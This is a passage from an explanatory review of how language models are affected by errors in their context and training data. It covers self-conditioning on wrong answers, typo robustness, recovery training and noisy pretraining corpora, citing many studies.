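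The gap between the two kinds of prompt therefore shrank from 28 to 16 points, so the late layers caused a little over 40% of the damage in GPT-J. The middle layers evidently didn't contain a complete right answer either. Removing the late layers also helped the other models, but sometimes very little. Accuracy with swapped labels rose by less than 3 points in GPT2-XL and less than 1 point in GPT-NeoX.

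Much of the late damage came from a few attention heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and raise the probability of their labels. Halawi and colleagues identified five such heads in GPT-J on a toy task with items such as "beet" labelled "sport". Removing them reduced the gap between correct and swapped labels by an average of 38.9% over the 14 other tasks, while removing five random heads barely reduced it.

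The researchers tested whether the model was only learning new names for the classes, rather than being misled, by labelling film reviews "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative". The middle layers did no better than chance with these labels, but they did better than chance when "Positive" and "Negative" were swapped. The early predictions in the main experiment therefore drew on the meanings of those words.

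### Careless sources, copied patterns and wrong approaches

Source inference is one explanation for these results, and the running-total task supports it best. Each turn has a new word and a new total, so copying an earlier answer can't explain a new mistake. GPT-3.5's wrong answers to new questions are also consistent with source inference, although ten wrong answers in a row could also suggest to the model that it is playing a game where the player must pick the wrong option.

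But GPT-3.5's error rate rose more gradually than a simple version of this account implies. Suppose one source in a million always answers wrongly and all the others are wrong 1% of the time. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the source is the unreliable one by 100. The chance that the next answer is wrong is about 2% after two wrong answers, 50% after three and 99% after four. GPT-3.5's error rate reached 70% only after ten wrong answers. Its predictions may have reflected many kinds of partly reliable source, or they may have changed less with the evidence than Bayes' rule requires.

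Another explanation is that models copy earlier text, which doesn't require estimating how reliable its source is. The attention heads in GPT-J copy labels, the small chat models repeated a randomly chosen option, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied correct programs as readily as other models copied wrong answers. But copying and inference about the source can lead to the same prediction. Someone who has given the same answer five times will probably give it again, so an ideal predictor would also expect the repetition. Copying heads could be part of how a network approximates that prediction.

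A model's earlier answer can also affect a later one when the later answer can't be copied from it. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of different yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He fixed the first answer and measured how much it shifted the second. Removing a single direction from the activations left at most 17% of this effect in every model. Most questions were matters of judgement, so the study measures consistency, which would spread an error as easily as a correct answer. Chat training sometimes changed the effect. When Armstrong pushed the activations along this direction, the second answer moved the opposite way for at most 21% of questions in the three base models, but for 96% in one chat model.

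The third explanation is anchoring, in which a wrong draft leads the model into an unpromising approach that it doesn't fully abandon. Anchoring fits the Game of 24 best, since the models' new attempts kept some of the draft's structure. It also explains why labelling the draft as wrong helped so little. Source inference gives little reason to expect this, because a document that says an attempt failed and asks for a better one will probably continue with a better one. People show anchoring too, and often stay influenced by a number or idea after learning that it is wrong.

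The evidence doesn't favour one explanation for every case. Anchoring requires an earlier attempt at the same problem, and exact copying requires an answer that can be reused. Where the context has neither, as in the running-total task, source inference is the most plausible of the three. However, the results on that task come from chat models, and the clearest evidence from base models is about copying. Chess-GPT's weaker play after random openings is still the best evidence that a model trained only on next-token prediction performs worse to match a source that appears weak.

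### How this differs from compounding errors

A well-known objection to language models is that small errors compound. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a model that has a 1% chance of getting each token wrong. After 200 tokens, the chance of at least one wrong token is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This calculation assumes that the error rate stays at 1% until the first mistake. It also assumes that only one sequence of tokens is correct, which is rarely true of prose.

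Self-conditioning means that a model's error rate rises after it makes a mistake. Suppose one model gets 1% of steps wrong regardless of its earlier mistakes, while another errs 1% of the time after a correct step and 90% of the time after a wrong one. Both have an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 steps, because their error rates are the same until the first error. But in the long run the second model gets about 9% of steps wrong. A test that records only whether a whole task succeeded can't distinguish the two models, so Sinha and colleagues had to score each addition separately.

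Higher accuracy per step also affects the two problems differently. If the error rate is constant, a model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so small improvements in accuracy allow much longer tasks. In a model that self-conditions, a lower error rate also delays the first mistake, but it doesn't help the model recover afterwards.

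Bachmann and Nagarajan treat compounding errors as a failure to carry out a plan during generation. The model may still have learned to predict each next token well, in which case a separate program that checks the output and backtracks could correct its mistakes. Their path-finding models, however, never learned to predict the first step, a training failure that checking can't fix. Self-conditioning doesn't require such a failure, since even an ideal predictor can assign a higher probability to mistakes after a mistake.

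### Training models to recover

Published text contains few examples of writers correcting a mistake, because people usually delete the mistakes they notice. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether adding such examples to the pretraining data helps. They used computer-generated school mathematics problems where the difficulty is working out quantities in the right order. The most common mistake is to start computing a quantity before the numbers it depends on are known.

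In models trained only on correct solutions, this mistake was often detectable in the activations as soon as the model had named the quantity. A probe on the activations was 99% accurate overall at detecting whether a quantity was ready to compute, and about 60% accurate when the model had just made a mistake. The model's accuracy improved when the researchers used the probe to send it back to the end of the previous sentence. But the model still had to find the right step by chance, which could take many attempts.

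Adding corrections to the pretraining data worked much better. Ye and colleagues inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each followed immediately by a note that the step was wrong and then the right step. Models trained on this text solved more problems than models trained on the same number of tokens of error-free text. Within a reasonable range, more inserted errors led to higher accuracy, even when about half the steps had one. The researchers didn't need to exclude the wrong steps from the loss.

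Based on the training objective alone, a model trained on text with inserted mistakes and corrections should reproduce the mistakes, but this model rarely made any. This may be because the mistakes were scattered, so sampling at a low temperature would still select the right step. In this training text, a mistake is also likely to be followed by a correction, so predicting the text well includes recovering from mistakes.

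It mattered when the corrections were added. Adding them to a model already pretrained on correct solutions, using a light form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters, didn't significantly improve accuracy. Updating all the parameters on a large amount of such data did improve it, but this is close to continuing pretraining.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried a similar method on existing chat models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. One in five solutions contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The researchers trained the models to predict the admission and the correction, but left the wrong step out of the loss.

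Accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two of the three models and did not rise for the third. The models had learned to catch planted errors but mostly missed the kind they made naturally. On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication it recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

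Wu and colleagues designed the planted errors to resemble natural ones, and in a check on multiplication their error generator could reproduce more than 95% of the models' real mistakes exactly. They conclude that the difference lies in where the errors occur. A planted error can appear at a step the model would have done correctly, so it is easy to spot, whereas a natural error appears where the model already assigns the wrong step a high probability.

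Reinforcement learning can make models less sensitive to planted errors. Nam and colleagues trained small chat models on questions with wrong answers already in the conversation and rewarded them for answering correctly. With three wrong answers in the context, Gemma-2-2B scored 55% on school science questions before training, 71% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 88% after training with the planted errors. But this training did not reliably help the models correct their own mistakes over several attempts.

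Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. When the context contained one wrong draft, this training raised the model's score on one set of competition problems from 18% to 41%, still below the 52% it reached without a draft. But the trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

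## How models read misspelled and scrambled words

A typing error in the context can affect a model's predictions in two ways. The model may recover the intended word and continue as if it were spelled correctly. It may also assign a higher probability to further errors, because the first one suggests a careless writer. An ideal predictor would do both. Researchers have closely studied how models recover misspelled words, but there is much less evidence on how misspellings change a model's predictions about the writer.

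### How a typing error changes the tokens

A person reading "hapyp" sees "happy" with its last two letters swapped, but a language model receives tokens instead of letters. The blog post *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5* explains that GPT-3.5 encodes "happy" as one token and "hapyp" as two, "hap" and "yp". Rearranging those two tokens can't produce "happy", so the model can't learn directly that two letters changed places.

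A model may recover the word if the same misspelling occurred in its training text, or if the rest of the sentence makes the word easy to guess. The post's author put errors into the key word of common-sense questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, and accuracy fell to 88.8%. Accuracy was lowest when the misspelling was far from the correct spelling or the sentence gave little help.

The two kinds of evidence combine by Bayes' rule, as in the cipher task. One of the prompts contained the question "Where does my boyd go after I am no longer living?", where "boyd" could be "body" or a surname without its capital. Suppose the sentence makes "body" 1,000 times as likely as the surname, people type "body" as "boyd" once in 2,000 times, and they forget the capital on the surname once in 10. The odds are then 5 to 1 for "body". If the sentence made "body" only 20 times as likely, the odds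 would be 10 to 1 for the surname. (These numbers are invented.)

### Typo neurons and typo heads

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that respond to misspellings. They gave ten open models dictionary definitions and had them name the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, which could turn "young" into "youneg".

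A misspelled word often has more tokens than the correct one, and a neuron, a single unit of the network, might respond only to that. The researchers therefore made a third version with correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelled one, for example by splitting "young" into "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron by

Δ = activation on misspelled text − max(activation on correct text, activation on split text)

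and called the 0.5% with the highest scores typo neurons.

All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 models also had many in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in the late layers. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the early and late layers repair words from nearby tokens and the middle layers use the wider context. They infer these roles from earlier research on what each part of a transformer does and didn't test them by varying the context.

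Removing the typo neurons from the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has 2 billion parameters, by setting them to zero lowered its accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%. Removing the same number of random neurons left it at 87%. But removing the typo neurons also lowered accuracy on correctly spelled definitions from 100% to 84%, a slightly larger loss. In the model with 27 billion parameters, both losses were 4 points. The name "typo neurons" therefore overstates how specialised these neurons are, since they also help the model with correctly spelled definitions.

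Tsuji and colleagues also looked for attention heads that behave differently on misspelled text. The most distinctive ones spread their attention across the context rather than concentrating it on a few tokens. In the largest Gemma 2 model, removing these typo heads lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95% to 67%, while removing random heads lowered it to 33%. The typo heads mattered more than random ones only in the smallest model. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the parts of a model that repair an error from the parts that the error disrupts.

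A single attention head may be responsible for much of a model's ability to recover a misspelled word when there is little context. In Llama-3.2-1B, a head in the first layer carries information between tokens of the same word. Given a prompt for the meaning of "comptuer", the intact model defined it as a computer. With that head's output set to zero, the model generated the definition "to be a part of something" and labeled the word a verb. Removing the head had no noticeable effect on correctly spelled text. The experiment was small, covered only one model, and mostly used words with their first two letters swapped. Other heads may serve the same function elsewhere.

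### How much accuracy typing errors cost

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces MULTYPO, a program that imitates people's typing errors on keyboards for 12 languages. It simulates hitting neighbouring keys, dropping or adding letters, and swapping two letters typed by different hands. On average, English speakers judged 10 out of 15 sentences with these errors natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 with errors that ignored the keyboard layout.

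One study tested 18 open models on five tasks, including school mathematics and translation. With errors in 10% of the words, the chat models' average scores fell by 4% to 10% of their original values. Larger models usually lost less. The smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% and the largest 3.7%. Scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another held up fairly well, but mathematics scores fell more. English was among the least affected languages, while Qwen's scores in Bengali fell by 17.5%.

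The models handled errors based on the keyboard layout better than errors that ignored it. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because people make similar errors in the training text. The chat models scored higher than their base models, but when the text contained errors, their scores often fell at least as much as the base models' did.

More recent models also lose accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues changed 10% of the words in each prompt, either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. The table shows average accuracy over four tasks: reading comprehension, physical common sense, choosing how a text continues, and school mathematics.

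| Model | No errors | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.4 against scrambled letters, and may have made it more sensitive to them. But the researchers gave the OpenAI models only 100 questions per task, so chance could account for some of the difference. On one task, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off scored 3 points higher when the letters were scrambled.

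Other studies also found that errors affect commercial models. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors and changes in spacing lowered the scores of even the largest models it tested by several points. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), GPT-4o mini's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 82.1% to 74.9% at a 5% error level, and to 68.8% with errors in 75% of words, so more than half of the loss had occurred by the 5% level. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors in the individual letters of Korean syllables did more harm than missing spaces, including in a model with 235 billion parameters.

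### Damaged numbers and scrambled words

Some of the losses in mathematics come from errors that no reader could repair. A swap that turns 48 into 84, for example, changes the problem but leaves a plausible number. Zhu and colleagues tested four open models on problems the models had solved in their original form. After letter swaps, the models got 77% of these problems wrong if a swap had affected a number and 33% if it had not. MULTYPO leaves numbers unchanged for this reason, so its results more directly measure how well models read misspelled words.

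An older experiment suggests that a strong model can read scrambled words well when the digits are left intact. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters of words but kept the digits. GPT-4 correctly restored a sentence that began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" as "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". The sentences came from recent news, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them.

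The recovery rate is based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. If a scrambled sentence is 40 changes away from the original and the model's version is 2 away, the recovery rate is 95%. GPT-4's recovery rate was above 95% even when every word was fully scrambled. The other models came fairly close to GPT-4 when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but fell far behind when all the letters were scrambled.

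When every word of the question was scrambled, GPT-4's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. GPT-4o lost 18 points on school mathematics in the test by Zhu and colleagues, where only 10% of words had swapped letters. The models and problems differ, but damaged numbers probably explain much of the difference in results. Cao and colleagues couldn't determine why GPT-4 did so well, but they suggest that its training text contained many errors, that its developers trained it to restore damaged text, or that the ability comes with model size.

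### Why unfamiliar fragments do harm

Misspellings make a prompt slightly longer in tokens, but length alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues added fillers such as "um" to school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy barely changed, from 84.5% to 84.0%, whereas swapped letters lowered it to 56.9%.

They argue that the damage comes from breaking words into unfamiliar tokens, which also receive a large share of the model's attention. Across 4,160 questions that open models had answered correctly without errors in the text, how much the words were fragmented was the best single predictor of a wrong answer. Their more controlled comparison is less convincing, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% on prompts padded with ordinary words to match the length of misspelled ones, which is between its scores for neighbouring-key errors (64.2%) and swapped letters (68.2%).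 Fragmentation also isn't enough by itself to cause much damage. Errors typical of scanned text broke up words even more but hardly affected a 70-billion-parameter model, perhaps because their fragments are more familiar.

Attention to the fragments is evidently useful, since suppressing it lowered accuracy on mathematics by up to another 31 points. The researchers then replaced parts of the model's processing of a misspelled problem with the corresponding parts from the correctly spelled version. Restoring only the attention pattern made three of four models worse, because it directed them to tokens with the wrong content. Restoring both the attention and the content recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

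Asking the model to correct the spelling first has mixed results. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions from 88.8% to 92.0%, but sometimes introduced mistakes when the error was hard to decipher. A fluent wrong word changes the question without the visible sign of error that an odd fragment gives. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote passages before answering questions about them, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it had altered content the questions depended on.

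### The Claude model that scored higher with typos

*Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* reports an apparent exception in tests of several Claude models on programming tasks with added errors. As the error rate rose to 16%, accuracy fell by 9% for Opus, a large model, but rose by 22% for Haiku, a small one.

Haiku's answers got shorter as errors in the text increased, which counts against the initial guess that harder-to-read text makes Haiku work harder, as difficult fonts are said to help students remember. Small models from four other families didn't improve with errors, and Haiku did worse with errors on two other benchmarks.

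Haiku's apparent improvement came from the way its answers were graded. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the grading program checked only the last one. With more errors in the prompt, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program missed fewer correct solutions. The improvement disappeared when every block was graded. The errors had changed the form of Haiku's answers without making them more accurate, which is easy to miss when a test records only scores.

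### Misspellings as evidence about the writer

There seems to be no good published test of whether a base model writes more misspellings after misspelled prose than after correct prose. In the chess experiments, a model's estimate of the players' skill affected its moves, which makes a similar effect with spelling plausible.

The closest evidence comes from correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens. For example, a model normally receives "happy" as one token, but a program can feed it in as "hap" and "py". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested such words on the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Both could repeat the intended word more than 90% of the time, but neither could distinguish an oddly split word from a real misspelling. The chat model still wrote fluent answers, while the base model produced nonsense that was only sometimes relevant.

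According to the paper, the base model probably imitates the apparent misspellings in its input. If so, a model can identify a word correctly and still continue in the style of someone who misspells it. But the base model may instead have been confused by input unlike its training text, and nonsense differs from what a careless typist writes.

Program code offers a rougher comparison. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found that a model was 7 to 200 times as likely to make a given type of error when the preceding code contained that type. For instance, 26% of completions had an undefined name when the context also had one. Source inference predicts this pattern, but copying could also produce it, and some files may contain more than one place where the same error is likely.

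Researchers could test this better by giving a base model the same passage with and without scattered misspellings, sampling continuations at a temperature of 1, and counting misspellings of words that hadn't appeared in the passage. A repeated "definately" might be copied from the passage, but a new misspelling of "separate" would suggest that the model had inferred something about the writer.

There is more evidence about chat models, which can change their replies to suit the user. *Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* collected 17,275 replies from four chat models to requests for advice on graduate school, varying the spelling in the requests but keeping the facts the same. As the share of misspelled words rose from zero to 20%, the replies became about 27 words shorter and slightly warmer, but the advice stayed equally specific, and the number and prestige of the universities recommended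 didn't change.

The same study found that errors in 20% of words lowered accuracy on school mathematics by about 0.6 points, far less than the drop Zhu and colleagues found with errors in 10%. The study used problems that an automatic system could rewrite at four levels of formality without changing their content, and the models solved nearly all of them. Misreading a word is probably less likely to cause a wrong answer when the problem is easy.

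Broader differences in style can matter more. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in the styles of many imagined people. The styles with the lowest scores most often belonged to people described as "less than high school-educated", teenaged or elderly. On one reading task, different models did badly on much the same styles (correlation 0.84). The models may have given worse answers because of who seemed to be asking, or because the rewritten questions were harder to understand.

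Chat models can also draw wrong conclusions from style. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to match three short texts to three real people of known age and gender. On the one item where a young person wrote formally, most of the models confidently chose the wrong person. A single item can't show how often this happens, and because the models were asked to guess, the result doesn't show whether they use such guesses in ordinary replies.

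### Training a model to read errors without writing them

Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025), in *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, tried to make models better at reading misspellings without teaching them to write any. They continued training five base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 64 million tokens of web text. They left half of the documents clean and inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters in a varying share of the words in the rest.

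The damaged words remained in the context but didn't count in the loss. At the correct words, the training target was the original model's whole set of probabilities, computed from the clean version of the text:

L = −(1/N) · Σⱼ Σᵥ P₀(v | clean context) · log P(v | noisy context)

Here j runs over the N tokens of correctly spelled words, v runs over the vocabulary, P₀ is the original model and P is the model in training. The loss is lowest when the trained model, given "Also tiem limits car be", predicts the same next word as the original model given "Also time limits can be". The method therefore also trains the model to ignore what misspellings suggest about the writer.

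All five models got better at correcting real typing errors. On a collection of these errors from the code-sharing site GitHub, Pythia-2.8B's share of exact corrections rose from 41.7% to 60.5%, and Llama3-8B's rose from 82.9% to 84.0%. The models also improved on kinds of error not included in the training, such as a hyphen in the middle of a word. Their performance on clean text hardly changed.

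To find out which parts of the method mattered, Kojima and colleagues trained Llama3-8B in several ways and had it sort news stories into four topics.

| Further training | Accuracy, clean text | Accuracy, real typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Next-token prediction on clean text | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Next-token prediction on noisy text | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Noisy text, damaged words left out of the loss | 63.3% | 48.5% |
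| Full method, also matching the original model | 83.8% | 80.7% |

Leaving out the damaged words prevented much of the harm from noisy text, but only the full method improved on the original model. Ordinary training on noisy text left accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics, so the model must have been mostly unable to give a valid answer. Even training on clean text lowered accuracy in this setup, which the researchers attribute to unstable training with small batches. The experiment is good evidence for the full method, but it probably exaggerates the harm misspelled targets would do in normal pretraining.

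## Noisy and damaged text in the training data

Every large pretraining corpus contains some damaged text, yet base models mostly write clean prose. How much the damaged text harms a model depends less on its amount than on where it appears in the documents and how easily the model can recognise it.

### How garbled text gets in and what it costs

Developers gather most of their training text with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces the garbled text in these downloads to decoding errors, websites' defences against crawlers and the huge number of unmaintained sites. Removing all of the garbled text would take more computing power than developers can usually spare. Even the Chinese text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer contained a good deal of nonsense.

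To measure the harm, Ru and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, after appending random tokens that made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They drew these tokens almost evenly from the vocabulary, but made about 100 of them more common because a few tokens dominate real garbled text. On clean text, the loss was about 0.2% higher with 5% noise than with none, and about 1% higher with 20%. A model of this kind has a loss of about 2.9 nats, so 1% is about 0.03 nats. Part of the increase arose because the models trained with noise were trained on fewer clean tokens in the same number of steps.

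The noise does so little harm because prose and garble hardly share any contexts. Suppose 5% of documents consist of tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, so that each token has a surprisal of 10.8 nats. Suppose also that a model of ordinary prose has a loss of 4 nats on a typical real token and 17 nats on a typical random one. By Bayes' rule, a random token at the start of a document raises the probability that the document is garble from 5% to about 96%, while an ordinary token lowers it to less than one in 10,000. From the second token of a prose document onwards, an ideal predictor therefore makes almost the same predictions as it would if the garble didn't exist.

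Ru and colleagues express this in terms of the loss. If no context occurs in both clean and noisy text, and α is the share of noise, then

L(all data) = (1 − α) · L(clean text) + α · L(noise)

A model with unlimited capacity could minimise the loss on clean text and the loss on noise separately. A real network may have to give up some accuracy on clean text to predict the noise better. The paper proves that below a certain share of noise, doing so raises the total loss, so training doesn't favour it. Predicting random tokens better also reduces the loss very little, since no model can get the loss on evenly distributed noise below 10.8 nats. The same reasoning helps explain why a model can learn English and French from one corpus, since the two languages, like clean text and noise, rarely share a context.

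Ru and colleagues also report a 1.5% drop in accuracy on other tasks, but this is weak evidence that noisy training data harms performance on them. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to sort texts such as film reviews. A linear classifier averaged 71.2% with the clean model and between 71.1% and 71.3% with the three noisy models described above. Accuracy dropped to 69.8% with another model, whose noise came from a narrow band of the vocabulary, although this noise had raised the loss on clean text less than evenly spread noise did. When a small neural network replaced the linear classifier, accuracy didn't fall at all.

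A model needs some capacity to keep junk separate from normal text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, added junk to 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The junk was either strings of made-up words or real documents with their words in random order. Both kinds raised the loss of a model with 15 million parameters. In larger models, the made-up words did less harm and the shuffled documents helped. At 330 million parameters and after long training, models trained on the normal text plus twice as much shuffled text beat models trained on the normal text alone. A shuffled document still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

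The advantage disappeared at the first token of a document, where no earlier text shows whether the coming words will be in order, so the model has to allow for both. Mohri and colleagues expect more serious harm from text that looks normal but is wrong, such as repeated fluent statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen.

### When noise makes training fail

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, found that noise can also make training diverge, so that the loss climbs and doesn't recover. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on ordinary documents with random tokens added between the real tokens or put in place of them. Because divergence depends partly on chance, they ran each setting 20 times with different random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5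 nats above its lowest point for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

Noise with a small vocabulary was the most harmful. Models diverged more often when the noise consisted of five different tokens than when it came from the full vocabulary of 200,000, and it made little difference whether the five tokens were common or rare in normal text. Real noise often has a small vocabulary too. Hash codes, for instance, which are random-looking strings that identify versions of a file, contain only digits and a few letters. Inserting noise between real tokens caused more failures than replacing those tokens with noise.

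Adding layers at a fixed width raised the divergence rate much more than widening the layers did. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of the tokens were noise.

In the runs that diverged, the scores that determine how strongly one token attends to another grew unusually large. They stayed well below the level typical of runs that diverge because the learning rate is too high, so developers can use the scores to tell the two problems apart. QK-layernorm, a standard technique that rescales the vectors behind these scores, prevented every divergence, even with 70% noise, where all 20 runs had diverged without it. The divergences therefore come from instability in how these networks train and are not an inevitable result of the training objective. Noise still raised the loss on clean tokens in runs that stayed stable.

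These results are consistent with those of Ru and colleagues. In a 10-layer model with 540 million parameters, even the most harmful type of noise caused no divergence at 30%. Ru and colleagues' main models had 12 layers and were trained with at most 20% noise of a milder type. They also trained only one model per noise level, so they would probably have missed a failure that affects 15% of runs.

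The position of the noise affects the loss even when training is stable. If random tokens replace 20% of the text and are scattered through every document, a model can't predict where the next one will appear. An ideal predictor must then assign 20% of its probability to noise at every position, which leaves each real token with about 80% of the probability it would otherwise have. This adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, to the loss on clean text. Ru and colleagues measured a rise of only about 0.03 nats when the same share of noise was in separate stretches.

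In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) replaced half of GPT-2's training targets with random tokens, and its loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59 nats. Reserving half the probability for noise adds −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats, to the loss, which accounts for nearly all of the rise. The increase doubles the perplexity, from about 18 to 36, though Peng and Jin call it modest. Training at this noise level converged only after they made the batches (the groups of examples processed in each step) 12 times larger.

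Zhang and colleagues didn't test noise in separate documents, so it remains unclear how much the placement of their noise contributed to the divergences.

### A wrong token as target and as context

Peng and Jin damaged only the targets. In normal training, a wrong token also becomes part of the context for everything after it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, measured the two effects separately. They wrote the training loss with two copies of the text, a context stream c and a target stream y:

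L = −Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

In ordinary training, the two streams are identical. Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens and put the damaged version in one stream, both or neither. The table shows how this would change the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove" if "book" replaced "kettle".

| Condition | Target after "She put the" | Context for the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | kettle | She put the kettle |
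| Target-only noise | book | She put the kettle |
| Context-only noise | kettle | She put the book |
| Standard noise | book | She put the book |

The researchers compared random replacements, drawn from the whole vocabulary, with plausible ones. To find plausible replacements, they had a small language model rank the possible next tokens based on the preceding text, then picked one ranked between 10th and 50th. These tokens fit what comes before, but the researchers chose them without looking at what comes after. In a sample of 128 positions, a model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 nats on the original tokens, 6.6 on the plausible replacements and 17.4 on the random ones.

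The researchers then trained GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on 9 billion tokens under each condition and measured how much its loss on clean text rose. When the wrong tokens were in both the context and the targets, plausible and random replacements did similar harm. Plausible replacements did less harm than random ones as targets but more harm as context.

The same reversal appeared in SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and in Qwen3 models after continued pretraining. With 10% of the tokens replaced, plausible replacements were 0.06 to 0.09 nats less harmful than random ones as targets and 0.04 to 0.07 nats more harmful as context. With 3% replaced, the differences shrank to 0.03 nats for targets and 0.01 nats for context.

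The loss explains the result for targets. A model trained on random targets has to assign probability to tokens that hardly ever come next in clean text. A plausible wrong word is sometimes the right word in a similar context, so less of the probability assigned to it is wasted.

A model can learn to ignore random tokens in its context because they are easy to recognise, but it can't reliably tell whether a plausible token is a replacement. Suppose a word has a 2% chance of coming next in clean text, and a 2.5% chance of being chosen when the researchers' program replaces a token at that point. If the program replaces 10% of tokens, then when the word appears there, it has a 12% chance of being a replacement. If the program chose evenly from 50,000 tokens instead, the chance would be about one in 9,000. A model trained on text with plausible replacements may therefore learn to rely less on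 ordinary words in its context, which would make its predictions worse on clean text. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

They did find that the harm depends on what comes after the wrong word. In a further experiment, they scored how well each candidate replacement fitted the preceding text and, separately, the next 16 tokens. When the replacement was the target, a better fit with the preceding text always meant less harm. When it was part of the context, a better fit with the preceding text meant slightly less harm if the word also fitted what followed, and more harm if it didn't. In the example, "book" fits "She put the" but not "on the stove", whereas "pan" fits both.

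### Text written by language models

Language models write by choosing tokens that fit the preceding text, so their output resembles a series of plausible replacements. To test the effect of such replacements, Yuan and colleagues divided human documents into 32-token stretches and had a frozen GPT-2 model replace 10% of them. The model wrote each replacement as a continuation of the human text before it, and the original text then resumed. The table shows GPT-2's loss on the replacements and how much they raised its loss on the next human token.

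| Replacement | Loss within the stretch (nats) | Rise in loss on the next human token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Model-written, sampled at temperature 1 | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| Model-written, greedy decoding | 1.2 | 9.6 |

The return to the human text was more surprising when the generated text before it was more predictable. A fluent passage creates strong expectations about what comes next, and the original author had written something else.

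When the researchers trained new models on such documents, generated stretches again did less harm than random tokens as targets but more harm as context. The difference as targets was larger, so generated text did less harm overall. When the replacements served as both targets and context, text generated with greedy decoding raised GPT-2's loss on clean text by 0.018 nats, compared with 0.025 for random tokens. In a separate comparison, text generated with nucleus sampling raised it by 0.009 nats, compared with 0.028 for random tokens.

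Few web pages switch between a model and a human author every few sentences, as the text in this experiment does. When a model writes a whole page, it writes the later text to fit the earlier text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much harm such pages do.

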